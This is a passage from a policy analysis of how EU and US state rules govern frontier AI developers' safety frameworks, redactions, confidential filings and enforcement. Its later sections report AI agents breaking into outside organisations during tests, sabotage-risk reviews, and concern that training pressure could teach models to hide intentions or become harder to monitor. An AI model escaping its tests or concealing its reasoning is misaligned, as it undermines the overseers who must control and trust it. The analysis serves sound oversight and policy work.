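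### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. In Zhu's view, the present rules require the wrong information, because a justification explains why a framework changed, and a changelog can describe how it changed in very general terms.

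The existing wording may already require companies to identify each change. California requires a justification "for that modification", and a company that never mentions a change has arguably not justified it. The AI Office could also interpret "how and why" as requiring signatories to identify every commitment they changed. But a company could argue that the "modification" is the revision as a whole, and an express duty to identify each change would rule out that interpretation.

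A list of the changes would take little work to produce, because the staff who edit a framework know what they changed and software can mark the differences between versions in seconds. It would be especially useful to anyone checking whether a company keeps its promises. Someone who reads only the latest version will assume that any commitment the company weakened without announcement was always that weak.

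The proposal has weaknesses. Companies would still decide which changes were material, unless lawmakers adopted a definition such as the study's six tests. A redline avoids that decision, but it can hide an important change among punctuation corrections. In the revision that Zhu traced, the company published nothing that showed the direction of two of the five changes. Company B could also list a change as "lowered from 99% to 95%" without explaining why 95% is enough, so lawmakers would do better to require a reason beside each weakening.

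Lawmakers could also require companies to keep every earlier version online, which SB 53 does not expressly do. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most advanced ones. Zhu found the change by comparing copies saved by the Internet Archive.

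## What is public, what only regulators see, and what is redacted

Zhu could trace changes in companies' frameworks only because the companies had published them. Much of what the new rules require developers to write will never be published in full. In the EU, a signatory gives the AI Office its full argument but can choose to publish only a summary. In the US states, developers publish their main documents, but these contain less reasoning than the EU documents, and developers may redact parts of them.

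| Document | What officials get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework | The full text | A summary, where necessary |
| EU Model Report | The full text, except what national security law forbids | A summary, where necessary |
| State framework | The published text | The published text, with any redactions |
| State transparency report | The published text | The published text, with any redactions |
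| State summaries on internal use | A confidential filing | Nothing |

European officials can therefore read an argument that the public can't see, while officials in California may know little more about a newly released model than anyone who visits the developer's website.

### The EU filing and the public summary

Under the Code drafted by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework. The signatory must also submit its Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to it. Trade secrecy does not justify withholding anything from either document.

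The national security exception is narrow but could matter for nuclear risk. If an American company tests a model with government weapons experts and the results contain classified information, US law would prevent the company from sending those results to EU officials. The officials would then have to judge the company's claim about nuclear risk without some of the best evidence. The Code doesn't require a substitute, such as an unclassified description of what the testers found.

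The public is entitled to much less than regulators. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It need not include the justification for releasing the model, the safety margins or the conditions under which the justification would fail. A developer could publish "We found all four specified risks acceptable, and we use filters, monitoring and identity checks" and give its reasons only to the AI Office.

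Measure 10.2 sets no minimum contents for summaries of frameworks. A summary could therefore leave out where the company has set its risk tiers, although these determine how much danger the company will accept on other people's behalf.

A developer would have a weak case for arguing that publication is never "necessary" because the AI Office already has the full report. The Code exempts developers from publishing summaries about models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and this exemption would be pointless if filing the report were always enough. Other companies also need some of the information. For example, a firm that builds laboratory software on a model can't guard against a weakness it doesn't know about. But the Code sets no deadline for the summary, so it could appear well after the model's release.

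California's law partly fills the gap. A large developer that operates in both California and the EU must publish a framework describing its approach to capability thresholds, and Europeans may learn more from it than from the EU summary. A start-up with revenue below $500 million does not have to publish one.

### Confidentiality at the AI Office

An official who finds a Model Report unconvincing is not free to publish it. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Recital 167 also lists public and national security, the integrity of legal proceedings and classified information as interests to protect.

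These confidentiality duties do not protect trade secrets in certain cases under EU trade-secrets law, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The EU AI Act's *Article 78* also does not stop authorities from issuing warnings, and it lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission. A British or American regulator could therefore see parts of a Model Report that are withheld from the European public.

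Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 favours companies because they can often block access just by claiming that information is a trade secret, while officials may disclose it only where "strictly necessary". This is partly a misreading, because the article applies the "strictly necessary" standard to the data that authorities may request. Signatories have in any case agreed to send the AI Office a full report without being asked.

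The concern about unsupported claims of secrecy is more persuasive for the public summary. The developer makes the first decision about what is commercially sensitive, and Measure 10.2 doesn't require it to mark or explain what it has removed. Readers may therefore not be able to tell whether even the most important information is missing.

Members of the public could ask the Commission for the full Model Report under the EU's general regulation on access to documents, which covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it has written. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A request for the full report would probably fail, but a request for a narrow passage, such as the conditions under which the developer's justification no longer holds, would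 have a better chance because the passage may reveal little about how the company builds its models.

### Redactions and confidential filings in the US states

California allows a developer to redact a published document only where this is necessary for one of these reasons, set out by the California Legislature:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
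- to protect public safety;
- to protect US national security;
- to comply with federal or state law.

A developer that redacts a document must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A useful explanation might be, "We removed two sentences about how testers defeated our filters, because the method still works." Readers would learn much less from "Redacted to protect trade secrets," but the statute doesn't clearly prohibit that explanation.

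Developers can redact text without official approval, and the state gets the unredacted version only if investigators obtain it. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the Attorney General access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request.

The redaction rule also applies only to text that a developer includes and then hides. A transparency report need only summarise the developer's risk assessments, so a company can leave out an awkward detail without saying so. The rule matters more for frameworks, which companies must publish in full, but companies still choose how much detail to write and have to explain only what they redact.

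The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask to see government records, but SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents, developers' summaries of risk from internal use of their models, and employees' reports to the state. The exemption makes it safer for a company to describe a serious weakness to the state, but it also prevents journalists from using a records request to check whether a developer's summary contained anything of substance.

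New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's, and a redaction that satisfies California should normally be acceptable there too. New York's regulator could use its rule-making power to ask for fuller explanations. In Illinois's machine-readable summaries, developers would need to mark redactions in the data as well as on the page, or software could treat a redacted result as a test that was never run.

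Both states' general public-records laws allow agencies to withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would cause competitive harm. A company could rely on these exemptions for much of what it files confidentially.

### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose a developer's internal report contains the following paragraph on its biological-risk safeguards. All the details are invented.

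"Our filters stop 98% of harmful biology requests in ordinary tests and 90% when skilled testers try to get past them. Most of the successful testers disguised their requests as questions about brewing beer. We trained the filters on 40,000 conversations labelled by our own biologists. The remaining risk is acceptable because, in a trial with 24 novices, those with the model's unfiltered answers planned a laboratory task no better than those with a search engine. We would reconsider if testers got more than 15% of harmful requests past the filters."

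The EU filing would contain all of it. The two public documents could look quite different.

| Part of the paragraph | EU public summary | California publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | "Our filters stop most harmful biology requests." | "Our filters stopped at least 90% of harmful biology requests in tests." |
| How testers got through | Removed to protect the safeguards | Blacked out: "attack method, removed for public safety" |
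| How the company trained the filters | Removed as commercially sensitive | Blacked out: "training data, removed as a trade secret" |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Not required | Not required |
| When the company would reconsider | Not required | Not required |

The California column describes the case where the developer copies the paragraph into its system card and then redacts it. If the developer writes a new summary instead, it can publish only the test results without explaining what it left out.

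The first two removals are easy to defend, because anyone who learned about the brewing trick could try it that afternoon, and a competitor could save months by copying the training method. Leaving out the trial is much harder to defend, because the trial reveals no valuable secret and the whole argument depends on it.

An official who reads the EU filing can see that the trial was small. If each group had 12 people and the model raised novices' success rate from 25% to 50%, the trial would have about a 14% chance of showing no improvement. Any statistician could point this out if the company published the trial's size. Otherwise, the public would have to rely on the AI Office to notice the problem.

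### What reviewers found behind Anthropic's redactions

Readers usually can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Since 2025, Anthropic has tried a partial remedy by letting METR read unredacted versions of its risk reports, which set out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. None of the laws discussed here requires developers to do this.

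METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed how much the redactions covered, whether the reasons given for them were right, whether they fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against public transparency, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of the reviewers' disagreements with the company.

The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations. Anthropic marked every redaction in place, and METR agreed that the hidden text was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse. METR still asked for a summary of the redacted evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, because METR's own conclusion partly relied on it. Anthropic added some details to the public version.

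The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, though one of these contained commercially sensitive material rather than intellectual property. It labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", to which METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, but that part of one could have been published with little harm.

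These corrections are modest, and they suggest that Anthropic was not using redactions to hide bad news in those two reports. But a report can also leave out information without marking the omission. METR received information in private correspondence that was in neither version of the Opus 4.6 report. Some of it was reassuring and led the reviewers to drop or soften their criticisms. Some was less reassuring, including that one set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems. The reviewers did not assess whether Anthropic should have put each of these facts in the report.

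Evidence withheld without a marked redaction was a bigger problem in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had no specific redactions to judge, but the section it reviewed relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see. The most important piece was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

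Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 had first given a different answer. The company had then contacted them to clarify. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The reviewers told Anthropic that its sentence was inaccurate and expected the company to correct it. A rule about redactions wouldn't have helped, because nothing in the sentence was redacted.

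Access also lets reviewers ask follow-up questions. During the 2025 review, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

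### The August 2026 report and a larger set of redactions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review of its misalignment section by one of the company's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything.

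According to the model's review, the section was candid and largely faithful, but Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about model alignment, and could have published an abstracted version instead. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but published the report anyway. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but this one had far more access than most outsiders get. Because Anthropic published the complaint about the redaction, readers at least know that something important is missing.

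In the autumn, outside reviewers examined the same report, using only the internal version, for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review but did neither.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the section on automated research, which differed in emphasis. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

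A factor of 1.97 is below two, so the public sentence wasn't false on that measure. But few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two or how unsure the company felt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low at the time. It also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

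The reviewers published a broader study on the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its rivals move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

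That difficulty would also arise in California, where a developer has to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so the most sensitive redactions could have the vaguest explanations.

The reviewers' terms have improved in one respect, since they can now tell readers more about redactions. In an earlier pilot with several companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, though readers still couldn't check that material themselves.

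### A parliamentary committee asks for the missing evidence

No public dispute seems to have arisen yet over a document filed under the Code or the state laws. The nearest case is a British one about METR's study of Anthropic. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to the company to ask about the basis for the redactions.

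Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter dated December 4 that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

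Anthropic has a real safety argument for secrecy here. If a method makes AI research much faster, publishing it could speed up the race that worries the committee. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed to a given redaction. The safety argument is also much stronger against publishing a method than against letting a few legislators read about it in confidence, although a committee may find it harder than a regulator to keep technical secrets.

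If the same evidence belonged in a Model Report, Anthropic, as a signatory, could not withhold it from the AI Office on commercial grounds.

### Proposals for tiered access

Other arrangements are possible between full publication and a filing that only officials can read. METR proposed some in a preliminary note of June 2025, titled "What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?" according to METR's *Updates*. Developers could share sensitive information with government bodies or outside researchers, or pass it through trusted intermediaries, according to a summary of the note by PulseAugur, a news aggregator.

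Officials could read the whole biological-risk paragraph, while approved researchers could read about the brewing trick and test whether the developer had fixed it. The public would see the size and result of the trial. Only the training method would need to be restricted to officials and perhaps an intermediary, since researchers could test the filters without it.

The intermediaries would need good security. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, as METR disclosed in August. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

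A company that chooses its own reviewer could stop inviting one whose verdicts it dislikes. Anthropic, for example, invited METR and kept the power to veto publication of some of the reviews. METR wants to let companies redact sensitive details but not give them a general veto. A regulator could go further and choose the reviewer.

California would be a natural place to try this, because developers there must already keep the unredacted text for five years. Lawmakers could require a qualified outsider to read it and publish a short verdict on each redaction, using METR's four points. Reviewing a report with five redactions would take little time, and although the work would take longer if a company had hidden most of its best evidence, the public would also have more reason to want the verdicts. Most of all, people would want to know whether the company's conclusion depends on the hidden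 text.

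## Who checks the documents and what penalties apply

Officials can check a developer's document in three ways. In a completeness check, they look at whether the document exists and covers the required subjects. In a compliance check, they look at whether the developer's practices match the document. In a review of the reasoning, they look at whether the developer's conclusion about risk follows from its evidence.

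For the cyber developer, the completeness check might take an afternoon. A compliance check would require the company's records, for example to see whether its monitoring system suspends an account after five blocked requests. Someone reviewing the reasoning would need the technical skill to notice that the argument fails if attackers can reuse a trick.

| Regime | Completeness | Compliance | Reasoning |
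|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
| California | Attorney general | Attorney general | Nobody |
| New York | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Attorney general | Nobody |
| Illinois | State officials | State officials; independent auditors from 2028 | Nobody |

In the states, the nearest thing to a review of the reasoning is a lawsuit over a misleading statement.

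### Checks inside the company

A signatory's own staff check its work before any official does. Commitment 8 of the Code separates four jobs, and the closest to an audit is the one the European Commission calls assurance in its October 2026 report on the commitment. The person who runs the company's risk management shouldn't also be the one who gives the board assurance about it.

At the cyber developer, the research head might be responsible for the risk, the chief risk officer might monitor it, and a head of internal audit might provide the assurance. The auditor could trace the filters' 85% success rate back to the testers' records, ask who set the limit at five blocked requests, and warn the board that nobody had tested whether tricks can be reused.

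The Code requires signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, an auditor can't run the model and has to take the research team's results on trust. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach to risk", though this is much harder for outsiders to check than an organisation chart.

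The October report interprets the commitment from its wording, its purpose and the surrounding law, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for each part of the commitment and a detailed checklist for dividing the responsibilities. The AI Office could use the checklist as a set of questions, although it doesn't amend the Code.

Internal auditors can see unreleased models, staff messages and abandoned tests that an official wouldn't know to ask about. But they work for a company that wants to sell the model, and the Code doesn't expressly require the board to follow their advice.

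### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission, acting largely through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out four main powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | What officials can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand a developer's documents and any other information they need to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
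| 92 | Evaluate the model themselves | The information they gathered is insufficient, or they are investigating systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's practices with the company, as "a first tool of choice". Its formal powers are for cases where these discussions are not enough.

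The power to evaluate a model is broader than the Act's short wording suggests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal the officials' test questions. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

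The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. When choosing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not require it to exclude everyone who has had such a contract. Doing so would leave few candidates, because many of the people best able to test a frontier model have worked for one of these companies.

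In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and finds on a first look that the developer has infringed the Act. The Commission could therefore legally stop a release, but it may not receive the developer's argument until release day, so it would need earlier warning, perhaps from a compliance dialogue or a whistleblower.

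Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. Each formal step it takes, such as an information request, restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. A developer could therefore still be fined in the 2030s for a careless justification it wrote in 2027.

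### Can the AI Office reject a justification?

The AI Office has no formal procedure for accepting or rejecting a Model Report. It can still contest a justification in steps, and the steps get more serious if the developer has no good answer. For the cyber developer, they might go as follows:

1. In a compliance dialogue, an official asks why the developer assumed that attackers' attempts are independent.
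2. The answer is vague, so the Commission formally requests any evidence for the assumption.
3. The developer has none. The AI Office consults the AI Board and has experts test the model. They find that one successful phrase makes every later request succeed, which gives an attacker a better than even chance.
4. The Commission asks the developer to fix the filters, or to restrict the model until it has done so. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
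5. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it.

By the fourth step the justification has in effect been rejected, though customers may have been using the model for months.

Article 101 allows a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied in response to an information request. Officials can therefore fine a developer for misreporting a test without proving that its model is dangerous. The fine may not cover a Model Report that the developer sent under the Code without being asked, because the wording seems to apply only to Article 91 requests. Officials could remove the doubt by formally requesting the same report.

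A fine for bad reasoning alone would be harder to defend. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine developers for infringing the Act, but the Code is voluntary, so a justification too thin to meet the Code isn't automatically an offence. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires. The developer could reply that it had assessed the risk properly but written it up badly. That defence gets weaker with each question the developer can't answer, since a developer that can't explain why its risk is acceptable probably hasn't worked that out.

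Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation and copyright, but it doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can request better safeguards only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing the model. Read literally, this makes withdrawal, the harshest measure, easier to request than better safeguards, although the requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate should discourage officials from starting with it.

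A shortage of staff and expertise may limit the AI Office more than the law does. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders about this in November 2026, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computation and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary.

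### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, declined to name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Receiving a request does not by itself imply wrongdoing, since Virkkunen said that others had received none because officials had already been in close contact with them.

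Virkkunen described questions on these subjects:

- how developers protect their models against theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative before the requests. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought was an understatement. The AI Office had by then also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could receive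 evidence that developers would not volunteer.

The subjects Virkkunen listed mostly concern what companies do. Information about them would help with a compliance check, but she didn't mention asking any developer to defend its view that a model's risks are acceptable. The Article 55 questions may have covered more than she mentioned.

Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which the company risks a fine. Article 101 doesn't require a second request, so sending one appears to be a matter of practice.

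In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the request by October 9. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays an earlier press report.

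According to Uuk, by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions come closer to reviewing the developers' reasoning, since a developer whose safety argument relies on monitoring would have to explain whether the argument still works.

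The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

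*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. Stanciuc also reports the opposing view, that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption can hardly cover all testing, because Article 55 requires developers to test their models, and it would be strange if the Act ignored how they did so. The case for applying the Act is weaker for an experimental model that the company never meant to sell.

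OpenAI told the AI Office about its agent's break-in at Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Act required this report but may not require one in future cases. If it does not, the AI Office would depend partly on voluntary reports to learn that a safety argument had failed.

### State attorneys general and New York's new office

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't publish a required document or breaks its own framework. To win, the attorney general needs evidence of what happened inside the company, but the law gives no agency a routine right to inspect. Enforcement therefore depends largely on incident reports, journalists and employees. California protects employees who report problems, but New York's law has no such protections, according to Davis Polk.

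New York divides the work between DIGIT, the office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general. DIGIT handles registration, reviews incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, and reports every year to the governor and legislature. It can pass what it receives to the attorney general, who can sue developers over missing documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow their frameworks. The attorney general has set up an AI unit for this.

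DIGIT will often learn of critical safety incidents sooner than California does. Developers must report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while California allows 15 days. Members of the public can also file reports, though DIGIT can choose whether to review them.

The department can make rules, but it must first publish a draft and take comments. A rule requiring developers to explain why their safeguards are adequate would give DIGIT some reasoning to review, but DIGIT would still need the power to reject a poor explanation. For now, an official who finds a summary unconvincing can ask questions or mention the problem in the annual report, and can refer the company to the attorney general if it seems to have broken the law.

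Davis Polk points out two limits on enforcement in New York. The penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up with $40 million in revenue could apparently skip its short transparency report without risking a fine. The act also provides no way to enforce its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer could be fined for lying about whether it had followed its framework, but apparently not for lying about how dangerous its model is. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, so a researcher who caught the lie could only report it to officials.

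### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance, starting January 1, 2028. Auditors don't need a scandal or a leak to begin a review, which is an advantage over a system that relies on lawsuits.

An auditor's findings depend on what the company has promised. Company B promised a written conclusion from its safety committee, so the auditor can ask for that conclusion for every release and compare its date with the release date. Company A promised only a review by senior leaders, so the auditor can confirm only that a meeting took place. A company could pass every audit even if its framework allows it to release almost any model.

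The audits should be useful outside Illinois too. If a developer uses one framework for the whole country, an auditor who finds that the developer has not followed it has probably also found a violation of California's law.

### How large the fines are

The maximum fines for a large company differ greatly between Europe and the US states. The last column uses the American laboratory from the earlier example, which has $20 billion in revenue.

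| Regime | Maximum fine | For the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York, documents and incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York, registration | $1,000 per day, plus unpaid fees and costs | $365,000 for a full year |

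The laboratory earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. A prosecutor could allege several violations at once, but the fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain a week's lead over a competitor by skipping a promised test. The company would worry more about publicity and what a court case might reveal.

In Europe, the maximum fine is a larger share of revenue for small companies. For the start-up, 3% of turnover is only $1.2 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies, which is more than a third of its revenue. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, and would presumably stay far below the ceiling for a minor breach.

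The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. The Act doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. Signing could count in a company's favour as evidence of good faith, but a signatory that ignored its commitments would find it hard to claim it hadn't known what the Commission expected.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

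The US government has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. In December 2025, about a week before Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365. According to Davis Polk, the order's directives, which include potential lawsuits against states, target "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order; Congress would have to override it by statute, or a court would have to strike it down. In early December 2026, California's law was still in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on January 1.

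California's and New York's laws may be hard to challenge as excessive, since they mostly require developers to publish what they already do. But the threat of a lawsuit gives DIGIT a reason to use its rule-making power cautiously.

New York's Department of Financial Services may let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. No such standard existed when Davis Polk wrote about the amended act.

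If Congress overrode the state laws, signatories would still have to send their Model Reports to the AI Office. But California could no longer penalise a company for breaking its published framework, and Illinois's auditors would have no state duties left to check.

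## What developers have filed and published so far

By December 2026, California's law had applied for eleven months and the EU's duties for sixteen. Most of the largest developers have published a framework, but very few public documents contain an argument that a particular model is safe enough to release.

### Frameworks by developer

| Developer | Public framework | Date | How it deals with acceptable risk |
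|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 19, 2025; since revised | Capability tiers and an approach to safeguards |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Capability levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm |
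| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Version 1.1 on July 14, 2025; revised in 2026 | Release of a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By December 2025; revised in 2026 | Four levels, from low to critical, with qualitative definitions |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 20, 2025 | Numerical thresholds for some risks |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By December 2025 | "Appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold |
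| Mistral | None found | | |

The exact 2025 dates for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from a Future of Life Institute survey, and Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks are listed in a December 2025 survey by METR. Both surveys are about a year old, so some of these companies may have newer versions.

All seven frameworks set rules for future decisions, so none includes a judgment that a particular model's risk is acceptable, or reasons for one. Some also leave it unclear why the company chose its thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's thresholds require a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone can check those numbers, but it isn't clear why a model that lied 49% of the time on MASK should pass.

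Mistral had not published the framework it promised at the Seoul summit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. This doesn't show that Mistral has broken any of the new rules. As a signatory, it must give its framework to the AI Office, but it has to publish a summary only where necessary. California requires a public framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

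Developers give their conclusions about particular models in other documents. The leading companies publish system cards, which can serve as the transparency reports California requires. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall level of risk and gives its decisions on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. Of the companies' published documents, these come closest to the justification the Code requires, but California doesn't require them.

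### What nobody outside the AI Office knows

Every developer in the table except Meta has signed at least the safety chapter of the Code. Each signatory should therefore have given the AI Office a Model Report for any new systemic-risk model it has put on the EU market since signing. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published a count of these reports or an assessment of their quality.

The public can't tell how long the justifications are, what safety margins the companies used, or which conditions they said would undo their conclusions. The public also doesn't know how often developers have avoided outside testing by arguing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an old one. The answer matters because it would show whether the exception covers mostly small models or has spread to flagship ones.

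The AI Office's information requests since August don't settle these questions. Officials may have found the reports thin, or they may have wanted information about older models or about companies that hadn't signed.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

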